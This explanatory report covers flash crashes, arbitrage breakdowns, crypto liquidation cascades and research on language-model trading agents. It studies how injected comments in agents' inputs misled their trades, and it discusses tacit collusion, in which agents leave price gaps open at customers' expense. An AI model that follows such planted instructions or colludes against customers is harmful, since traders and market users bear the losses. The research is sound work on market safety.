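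Borrowed money makes this sharing riskier. If traders on the other three venues have borrowed to buy coins, a price below $99.20 might force them to sell 500 coins on each venue. Arbitrage would then set off 1,500 coins of extra selling, and all four prices would fall to about $98.60. The original seller would still do much better than at $96, but traders who had nothing to do with the first sale would lose their positions. With enough borrowing, spreading the fall could do more harm than good.

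Arbitrageurs also stop trading when markets are under stress. They may doubt that the prices they see are current, reach the limit of what they can hold, or have their money on the wrong venue. An exchange may also cancel trades made at extreme prices, as bookmakers do with bets at mistaken odds.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and trades on the CME exchange in Chicago. SPY is a fund that holds the shares in that index and trades on stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs trade the two against each other.

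The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American derivatives and securities regulators, published their account of the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main steps. All times are New York time.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would try to sell 9,000. If fast traders then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, it would try to sell 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived.

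From 2:32 to 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts. Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs bought some of them at first. The arbitrageurs also sold SPY or individual shares, which moved the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

By 2:45:28, the E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and buyers' waiting orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction.

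**2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the E-mini steadied and began to recover, followed by SPY.

At 2:46, many individual shares were still falling. Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from retail customers, some of whom had standing orders to sell if the price dropped to a certain level. By 3:08, the E-mini was close to its earlier price.

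### What the fast traders and the arbitrageurs did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They used the earlier days to identify accounts that bought and sold constantly without building up large positions. The 16 most active of these, which they call high-frequency traders, accounted for about a third of trading volume.

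These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund was trying to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. But their trading was related to the price in much the same way as on ordinary days, whereas the slower market makers changed their behaviour. The high-frequency traders don't seem to have started the crash, but they lacked the capacity to stop it and had no duty to do so.

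In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Another group bought most of the difference, probably because its members were selling shares at the same time and could therefore hold larger positions. At this stage, arbitrage slowed the fall in futures by spreading it to shares.

Arbitrage then seems to have broken down. Menkveld (2017) writes in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that he and Bart Yueshen found that prices for the same thing on different venues drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. This happened both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares that crashed hardest. A large seller normally reaches buyers on every venue through arbitrageurs, but once they stop, the seller reaches only the buyers on one venue.

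The gap between the E-mini and SPY lasted into the recovery. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, when the gap was widest, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. The fund sold most of its contracts after the breakdown. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling then cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the whole sale.

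### Where the accounts disagree

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kirilenko and colleagues saw who traded futures but not what the same firms did in shares, while Menkveld and Yueshen compared prices across markets. Arbitrageurs could have absorbed most of the selling for ten minutes and then stopped. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose paper is also titled *The Flash Crash*, call their evidence "suggestive", since the price gaps between markets could be a symptom of the crash instead of a cause.

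CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' emphasis on the fund because the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. Those percentages are a poor guide to the pressure on prices, because much of the volume came from traders who bought and resold within minutes. The 35,000 contracts the fund had sold by 2:45 were more than 30 times the buy orders left on the book.

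A third study, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), used data on every order in the E-mini and supports the regulators' explanation. It casts doubt on the American government's 2015 accusation that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead other traders. It found that sell orders far from the current price did pile up in the hour before the crash, but that such orders had almost no effect on later prices.

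They also found a reason arbitrageurs may have doubted the SPY prices they saw. Public reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. Because the market was losing 5% in three and a half minutes, the price in a report that old could be wrong by about 2%, twice the widest gap between the E-mini and SPY. The recovery began just after the reports started being labeled as late.

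The five-second pause came at almost the same moment, and many people credit it with the recovery, so it is hard to say what ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence on the delays preliminary. Professional arbitrageurs usually buy faster data directly from the exchanges, so late public reports may have misled them less than they misled other traders.

### Forced selling in crypto

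Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, which track a coin's price and never expire. A trader might deposit $1,000 as collateral and hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes it, earlier, perhaps after a 9% fall. The exchange's sale pushes the price down further, which can trigger liquidations in other accounts.

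The size of such a cascade depends on how much new selling each sale sets off. If every dollar of forced selling leads to another 50 cents, the total is $2 for each initial dollar (1 + 0.50 + 0.25 and so on). At 80 cents the total is $5, and at a dollar or more the selling would continue until no borrowed positions remained. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports that the October 2025 cascade was below that one-dollar threshold and needed continued selling from outside to keep going, and it classes the cause as external. The study had detailed enough trade records to measure only this one historical cascade.

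The outside cause of the crash was President Trump's threat to put 100% tariffs on China. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 24 hours, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Galaxy is a crypto investment firm that holds stakes in two of the exchanges involved, Binance and Hyperliquid. The liquidations hit about 1.6 million accounts, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*.

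Several sources make it possible to reconstruct the order of events during the hour. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured how many firms were supplying liquidity, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) studied positions that Hyperliquid forcibly closed. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) and the crypto news site AMBCrypto report Binance's own findings.

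| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump announces the tariff threat | Galaxy |
| 21:00 | The average token has the equivalent of 2.8 liquidity providers, down from 8.7 at 18:00 | *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* |
| 21:16 to 21:21 | Hyperliquid closes many winning positions by force | *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* |
| 21:18 | Transfers between customers' accounts within Binance slow down | AMBCrypto |
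| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their lowest point | The Block |
| 21:36 | Binance's reference prices for USDe and two other tokens start to go wrong | AMBCrypto |
| 21:42 to 21:51 | USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, falls to about $0.65 on Binance | Galaxy |
| 21:51 | Transfers within Binance return to normal | AMBCrypto |
| 22:15 | The reference prices return to normal | AMBCrypto |

Market makers had started to leave before the news. At 20:00, the average token already had the equivalent of only 5.2 liquidity providers. An hour later, 73% of tokens had fewer than three, and the largest provider supplied about half of the liquidity. According to Binance's January 2026 review of the crash, market makers' automatic risk controls withdrew their orders. MEXC reports that this left most exchanges with no bids. High fees on Ethereum also delayed the transfers that arbitrageurs needed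 to bring prices back together.

### When an exchange closes a winning trade

In perpetual futures, every bet on a rise is matched by a bet on a fall, and the losers' collateral pays the winners. If prices fall so fast that the losers' collateral runs out before the exchange can sell their positions, the exchange first covers the shortfall from an insurance fund. Once the fund is empty, it closes some of the winners' positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) traces the method to the exchange Huobi in 2015 and calls October 2025 its largest use, when several venues resorted to it at once. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way in one day.

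Closing a trader's profitable bet by force protects the exchange but can push selling to other venues. For example, a market maker might hold $1 million of bitcoin on one exchange and a $1 million bet against it on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the bet, the firm keeps its profit so far but loses money if the price keeps falling. It has to sell the bitcoin on the first exchange or find a new hedge when hardly anyone is trading. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that losing one side of a perfectly hedged portfolio can lead to the liquidation of the rest.

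Firms that lose hedges like this may also be slower to come back. According to Unhashed's *Crypto’s liquidity crisis isn’t over*, BitMEX, which competes with the exchanges concerned, blamed forced closing for a worldwide fall in liquidity that lasted through the end of 2025. *Autodeleveraging* found that total open positions on Hyperliquid fell by nearly half and did not recover, while those on Binance did. Both exchanges force-close positions, so forced closing alone can't explain the difference.

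### A dollar token at 65 cents

While USDe traded at about $0.65 on Binance, it stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on the blockchain exchanges Curve and Uniswap, and its issuer, Ethena, was still exchanging it for its full value. Someone who bought at 65 cents on Binance and sold at a dollar elsewhere would have gained 54%.

Arbitrageurs buying USDe on Binance needed dollars in the right account there and a way to withdraw the tokens. From 21:18 to 21:51, customers had trouble moving money between their ordinary and futures accounts within Binance, and USDe was at its cheapest entirely within that period. Arbitrageurs also had to trust that Binance would still pay out afterwards. Sellers of USDe on Binance therefore had to rely mostly on buyers already there.

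Binance also let customers use USDe as collateral and valued it at the price on Binance's own market, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. When that price fell, a customer who needed $8,000 of collateral and had deposited 10,000 USDe would be liquidated because Binance now valued the deposit at $6,500, even though Ethena would have paid about $10,000 for the same tokens. Binance's liquidations continued while the money that could have corrected the price was stuck.

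Binance and its rival exchange OKX still disagree about how much this mattered. According to CoinGecko, OKX's head argues that a Binance promotion paying 12% interest on USDe encouraged customers to borrow against it repeatedly, which turned a shock into a breakdown. Binance replied that the market had reached its low before USDe fell sharply, and that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before its reference prices went wrong. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched".

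The timing supports Binance's account of how the crash started. But Binance accepts that the wrong prices contributed to some liquidations. If its 75% figure holds across the market, the remaining quarter of the $19 billion in liquidations would be almost $5 billion. Binance paid $283 million to customers harmed by its own faults and says it set aside another $300 million for other affected users (Binance, 2025). Galaxy notes that Binance took nothing back from the traders who had profited.

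Outsiders can't easily check Binance's version. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so researchers have to estimate them from other data.

### Halts, price bands and their limits

After 2010, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies generally can't trade more than 5% away from their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every American exchange. A share worth $40 can no longer fall to one cent in three minutes. Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 halt the whole stock market, and CME stops its stock index futures at the same time.

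| Venue | Main safeguard | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| American shares | Price bands, pauses and market-wide halts | All American stock exchanges |
| CME stock index futures | Price limits and short automatic pauses | CME, coordinated with the stock market for the largest halts |
| Binance | Circuit breakers and checks on reference prices | Binance only |
| Event contracts | A price between 0 and 1 dollar, and buyers who normally pay in full | Each venue separately |

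Binance tightened its checks after the crash and gave other exchanges' prices more weight in its reference prices, according to AMBCrypto. It also added a minimum price for USDe and the tokens' redemption value to the index it uses. Galaxy warns that this replaces one risk with another, because an index based on redemption value could continue to overvalue worthless collateral if the company behind a token really failed. Bloomberg's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026) reported that Binance also barred token issuers from sharing revenue with market makers in March 2026.

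Someone who pays 46 cents for a YES event contract can't lose more than that, so the venue never needs to sell the contract by force. The price can still collapse on a false report, but the collapse won't set off liquidations. Polymarket's perpetual futures, which it launched this year, don't have this protection.

A halt on one venue can push selling onto the others, because the seller still needs to sell. In the four-venue example, arbitrage spread the sale of 4,000 coins across the venues, and the price fell by $1 on each. If venue A halts at the start and the seller can trade elsewhere, the other three venues each absorb about 1,333 coins and their prices fall by about $1.33. If three venues halt, the price on the last one falls by $4. Traders who can't close a position on the halted venue may also sell the same coin on another to protect themselves, and some traders will sell early if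 they expect a halt.

A halt across all venues avoids this and gives buyers time to bring in money, but no common authority can order one for crypto exchanges, which operate in different countries and sometimes run on blockchains that no single company controls. Outages can combine the worst features of both approaches, as in October 2025, when Binance's transfers slowed while its trading and liquidations continued.

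### Have AI agents caused a crash?

No published study or official report attributes a crash to AI agents. The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule about volume. In 2025, the exchanges' liquidation systems followed fixed rules about collateral, and the exchanges closed winning positions by fixed formulas. Market makers' software may include learned models, but the automatic controls that Binance describes seem to be ordinary risk limits. Flash crashes also hit American government bonds in 2014 and, as *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* notes, ether in 2017, long before language models could trade.

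The evidence is limited, however, because few autonomous agents were trading real money when the market crashed in October 2025. The first season of Alpha Arena began after the crash, and Robinhood did not admit outside agents until May 2026. Public trade data also might not show whether agents caused a crash. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to set the behaviour of simulated traders, so it is not evidence of what agents did in a real market.

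Agents that consult a model every few minutes would have been too slow to help in the 2010 flash crash, when the main fall took about four minutes. They might do better in a case like USDe's, where the price gap lasted at least fifteen minutes and someone with dollars already in the right account could have bought. An owner trading without borrowed money would not be liquidated while waiting for the price to recover.

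Agents would also need to judge whether a price gap between venues was an opportunity or a warning. Menkveld and Yueshen propose monitoring these gaps as an early sign of a crash, because the shares whose prices first drifted apart across venues were the first to fall in 2010. A gap of 1% could mean a quick profit, or it could mean that better-informed arbitrageurs have already left the market.

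## Do AI agents all trade the same way?

Agents that run on similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so a crowd of them may be little more reliable than one or two. This matters most for agents that trade on news or on an opinion about what something is worth. Arbitrage agents that compare two prices for the same thing don't need such an opinion, so they are less exposed to shared mistakes. But similar arbitrage agents could still misread the same contract or have to sell at the same moment.

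### Why more agents may not mean less error

If a hundred traders misjudge a coin in different ways, their mistakes mostly cancel out when their orders meet. If they all make the same mistake, nothing cancels. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gives a formula for the cases in between:

Variance of the average error = (1 − r)s/N + r × s

Here *s* is the variance of one agent's error, *N* is the number of agents, and *r* is the correlation between two agents' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Adding agents shrinks the first part of the sum but leaves r × s unchanged, so the sum cannot fall below r × s.

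The researchers measured *s* at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which makes *r* about 0.48. Ten agents then leave a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent. A thousand agents leave 0.010, which is about what two independent agents would leave.

An agent's error here is the part of its order that the gap between a share's value and its price doesn't explain. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the agent should buy because of the $20 gap, but any extra buying because the price rose recently is error.

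The researchers measured these errors by giving seven models 64 invented trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each model about each scenario five times, averaged the answers, and compared the errors of all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general benchmarks made more similar errors. Whether the same company made both models had no significant effect. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, though, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

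Models may resemble each other because companies train them on overlapping data. Another likely cause is preference training, a late stage that rewards a model for giving the kind of answer people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of an open model from before and after this stage. The correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

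They also had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions in a simulated prediction market. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy, and using forty copies did no better.

Mixing models helped somewhat. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate. The questions were about common misconceptions, so the test may overstate how often models are wrong together.

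### Right together and wrong together

Acting alike is useful when the agents are right. In the simulated market from the first section, prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and then fell to $90. With only language-model traders, the price differed from the true value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did better because it traded more shares for each dollar of mispricing.

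The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were generic and mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

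This is a harsh test because every agent read the same comments in every round, and the comments contained an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. Each market also had only one kind of model and one asset. Agents in a real market would have other sources to check, though they might all check the same ones.

### Agreement in live signals

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's daily calls to buy or sell shares in 24 large companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same share, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three equally accurate but independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

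These figures overstate how alike the models were, because Zhang didn't count a decision to hold as a call. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, yet almost none of those appear among the three-way calls, so at least one of the other models must have made no call on most of the days DeepSeek said to sell. The models seem to have differed more in when they made a call than in whether it was to buy or sell.

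A varied group of agents can behave like a uniform one when agents built on one model place most of the orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) set up markets with five agents each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and changed only the wording of company news. In one test, when a layoff announcement included an explanation as well as the facts, Mistral agents traded at 75% of opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

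Wording doesn't always have this effect. In a second test, about a company raising money, the wording changed which models traded but hardly changed the balance of orders, because the models' responses offset each other. In a later test with six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from one family to another. In half of the events, rewording the opinions changed which families gained. All the models were small, so stronger ones might react less to wording. Still, the number of models traders use doesn't show how varied their orders will be on a given day.

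Agents could also act alike because they copy each other, but the evidence on this is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that models that could see other agents' recommendations strayed further from their independent judgement than people had in an experiment on music downloads, although the two tasks differed. Models that don't reason before answering strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as those that do.

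In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models followed fake analyst ratings about 30% of the time, with rates from 10% to 60% across models. Models may give more weight to an opinion written in their instructions than to one they have to infer from other people's trades, which could explain the conflict. No one has tested which behaviour prevails in live markets.

### One false headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what happens when many agents react to the same news. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in various market conditions. Some prompts included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the report, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

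The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities from the first step. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100. The false headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model they followed.

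Most of the price drop came from how fast the agents sold. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. When one large seller sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell 2.6%. When the agents sold the same number, mostly within four minutes and each in a single order, it fell about 9.6%.

Some models were fooled more often than others. Wang and Saxena also showed them past hoaxes, including a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. Luna almost always held its shares after seeing the tweet, and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, but in 96% when the researchers replaced the name "Barack Obama" with "the President". Gemini had apparently recognised the original hoax, which wouldn't help it detect new ones.

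In a separate test with no headline, a large sale from outside pushed the price down 9.2%, roughly the size of the 2010 flash crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sells a holding that is losing money. With Gemini agents, it fell 10.8%. Luna agents made no difference because they didn't trade on price changes alone.

### Halts and limits outside the model

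Wang and Saxena tested safeguards that work without prompting the model. An automatic halt blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A hard limit caps the agent's holding at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. A third safeguard lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

| 400 DeepSeek agents | Average fall after the false headline | Average fall after the large outside sale |
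|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The hard limit has to stop the agent from trading, not sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically after a 3% loss, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, triggering more sales. Simulated American price bands never paused trading after the headline, because the average price used to set them fell with the market.

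Even in an hour without a shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The drawbacks of these controls are small compared with the losses they prevented, but few published designs have them. Wang and Saxena checked seven trading agents with public code and found that none enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

Using several models helped less than these safeguards. With a mix of all three models among the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in every run. Spreading the agents' decisions over time helped more than mixing models. When each agent decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

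Kohli (2026) reached a similar conclusion about timing in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using a different simulation in which agents managed clients' savings across 20 shares. Models with similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so they crowded into particular shares without causing the whole market to fall. Widespread selling came from automatic risk rules that reacted to the same price moves. Spreading customers across more model providers barely changed the worst market-wide selling (+0.2%). Combining varied rule thresholds, slower trading and pauses when agents made up too much of the trading cut it by 63%.

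It is hard to estimate how many agents a real crash would take. In a market five times deeper than their original one, Wang and Saxena needed 1,500 agents to cause a crash, about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. A real crash would probably take far more accounts, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same share and can sell all of it without its owner's approval, while many of Robinhood's customers were only experimenting.

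Other assumptions make the simulated market too stable. The traders who buy below $100 know the true value and never leave, whereas many market makers and arbitrageurs withdrew in the crashes of 2010 and 2025. With half as many of these buyers, the outside sale alone pushed the price down 18.4%, and adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 31.6%.

### Arbitrageurs, manipulators and herd-followers

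Agents with the same model can behave differently if their owners give them different goals. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent by trial and error on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. They rewarded the "rational arbitrageur" for steady returns with little risk, the "manipulator" for trading often, and the "herd-follower" for following recent price moves.

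| Agent | Hours with a loss of more than 2% | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Moderately frequent | Steadiest returns relative to risk, despite large swings |
| Manipulator | Fewest, but they lasted longest | Good spells followed by sharp declines |
| Herd-follower | Most frequent, but short | Did worst when prices reversed |

These losses are the agents' own, not the market's, because the researchers trained each kind of agent separately and its trades had no effect on prices. They ran the training once per set-up and judged the patterns by eye. Two of the arbitrageurs learned never to trade. The word "arbitrageur" is also misleading, because the agent only chose how much of one coin to hold and never compared prices on two venues.

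In Aldridge's follow-up paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), trades do move prices. In its mathematical model, herd-followers sell after a fall and buy after a rise, while other traders do the reverse. If each group can move the price about as much as a typical piece of news, a fall has an 84% chance of continuing into the next period when herd-followers dominate, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. When the opposing traders dominate, the chance is 16% and the average is 1.2 periods.

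The two markets have the same volatility and the same share of falling periods. A regulator who watched only volatility or the number of large losses couldn't tell them apart. They differ in whether one price move predicts the next. In the real data on the three coins, one move almost never predicted the next, so neither group clearly dominated at the hourly scale over the whole two years.

Aldridge also let profit-seeking traders choose a side, and none opposed the herd. Opposing it loses money on average because the herd's next orders push the price further in the same direction. Traders can profit by joining in early, and they gain more when others do the same. In a simulation, nearly all learning agents gave up riding the herd when 15% of them started out doing so. When 40% started out riding it, almost all ended up riding it, and price falls lasted 3.6 periods instead of 2.6.

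According to Aldridge, the opposing trades have to come from somewhere else, such as market makers who earn a fee for taking the other side, or arbitrage against an outside price. In this model, market makers all leave at once when the number of traders trading along with the herd gets high enough, and they return only after it has dropped well below that level.

### Is arbitrage safer than trading on news?

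An arbitrageur between two venues can compare prices with an outside price, which Aldridge's traders lack. Suppose a false headline leads agents to sell a coin on exchange A until it costs $91, while it still costs $100 on exchange B. Arbitrageurs will buy on A whether or not they believe the headline, because they can sell for more on B. If they all think alike, they close the gap sooner. But if the agents sell equally on both exchanges, the price falls to $91 on both, and arbitrageurs have no gap to trade on, so arbitrage doesn't correct the error.

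Evidence from real markets suggests that similar arbitrage programs don't necessarily cause harm. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) studied computer trading in currencies and found signs that the programs' strategies were highly correlated, but this didn't seem to make the market worse on average. Computer trading also reduced three-currency arbitrage opportunities like those Foucault and colleagues counted. However, the programs followed fixed rules, and an average can hide a few very bad days.

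Language-model agents add a risk that those programs didn't have, because they also judge whether two contracts are the same. Suppose 50 agents each wrongly match 2% of contract pairs. If their mistakes are independent, about one agent is wrong about any given pair, and its orders barely move the prices. But if they all use the same model, they could all be wrong about the same 2%. Their orders would then push the prices of two different contracts together, and they could all lose money on the same day. Other traders might take the matching prices as proof that the contracts were equivalent.

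Similar arbitrageurs can also lose money when they need to sell. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that bought some shares and bet against similar ones suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* tests the theory that funds with similar portfolios were all selling at once, and finds evidence that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. In a passage reprinted in *Short Interest Crowding and Liquidity Crisis*, the economist Jeremy Stein later pointed out that an arbitrageur cannot know in real time how many others hold the same position.

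Those funds were betting that the prices of related shares would return to their usual relationship, which is riskier than buying and selling the same coin. But a gap between two exchanges can also widen before it closes, as in Shleifer and Vishny's example of German bond futures. If many agents have the same loss limit, they might all close their positions at the same point and leave the gap open.

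Safeguards for arbitrage agents therefore need to be designed differently from those that Wang and Saxena tested. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a coin on exchange A and has a $10,000 bet against it on exchange B. If the coin falls 5% on both, the agent loses $500 on A and gains $500 on B. A 3% loss limit applied only to A would stop the agent even though it had lost nothing overall. An automatic halt could also block the agent between its two trades, leaving it exposed to changes in the coin's price. It would be safer to apply the loss limit to the pair and to let a halted agent complete a trade that offsets one it has already made.

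## Could arbitrage agents collude instead of compete?

Arbitrage agents could in theory earn more by leaving price gaps open than by racing to close them. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication. Simple learning programs have colluded this way in simulated markets, but the evidence on language models is mixed. Collusion probably wouldn't last in most arbitrage markets, because newcomers can enter easily. It is more plausible where a few firms do nearly all the trading.

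### What holding back would look like

In the earlier example of two small venues, a 4-cent gap shrinks by one cent for every 250 units traded. A lone agent earns $10 per gap by leaving 2 cents open, while two competing agents leave 1.33 cents open and earn $4.44 each. If they each traded only 250 units, they would leave 2 cents open and earn $5.00 each, together matching the lone agent's profit.

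The extra profit comes from customers, who sell for a little less on the cheaper venue and buy for a little more on the more expensive one. But each agent can earn more by cheating. If its rival sticks to 250 units, an agent that trades 375 earns $5.63. It has a reason to hold back only if cheating would lose it more in later profits than it gains today.

### When restraint pays

The calculation is simplest if a cheater can take the whole gap before anyone else reacts. Suppose *n* agents share a gap worth V dollars each round. An agent that cheats gets V once. Its rivals then race for every later gap, and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round, so that a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now. Sharing forever is worth:

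V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = V / (n(1 − δ))

Restraint pays if this is at least V, which means:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For collusion to hold, δ, the weight each agent puts on profits in the next round, must be at least 0.5 for two agents, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If gaps return within minutes, interest hardly matters and δ is mostly the probability of another round, so two agents need only an even chance that the gap will return.

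The thresholds change if a cheater can't take everything. In the example with two venues and two agents, cheating gains 63 cents once, and the competition that follows costs 56 cents in every later round. Restraint then requires a weight of at least 0.53 on the next round's profit. With ten agents, it requires at least 0.75.

The condition depends heavily on each of its assumptions: that the gap keeps returning, that rivals can see who cheated, and that nobody new enters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold when cheating may go unnoticed. Applied to two agents sharing a gap, its formula gives 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that the rival notices. The threshold is 0.67 if the rival notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten.

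The risk of newcomers lowers δ, the weight agents place on future profits. If each round carries a 5% chance that the price gap stops returning and a 5% chance that a newcomer starts taking all of it, δ is about 0.90, which is just enough to sustain collusion among ten agents but not eleven.

Collusion is also hard to sustain when a price gap has a known last round. No agent has a reason to hold back in the last round, so none has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Two contracts on the same election have this problem, but contracts on tomorrow's temperature don't, because the venue lists new ones every day.

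Arbitrageurs do have one advantage over sellers who collude on prices. A seller punishes a cheater with a price war, which costs the seller money too, but an arbitrageur can do it by trading as much as it profitably can, which it would want to do anyway.

Even when the condition holds, agents may compete. An agent whose rivals take everything they can gains nothing by holding back alone, so competition is also stable. Experiments are needed to show whether real programs hold back.

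### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, which modeled shops rather than traders. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for each action in each situation. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so it kept 3,375 scores. It chose at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest score for the current situation.

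Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate, yet on average they gained 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The share was 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

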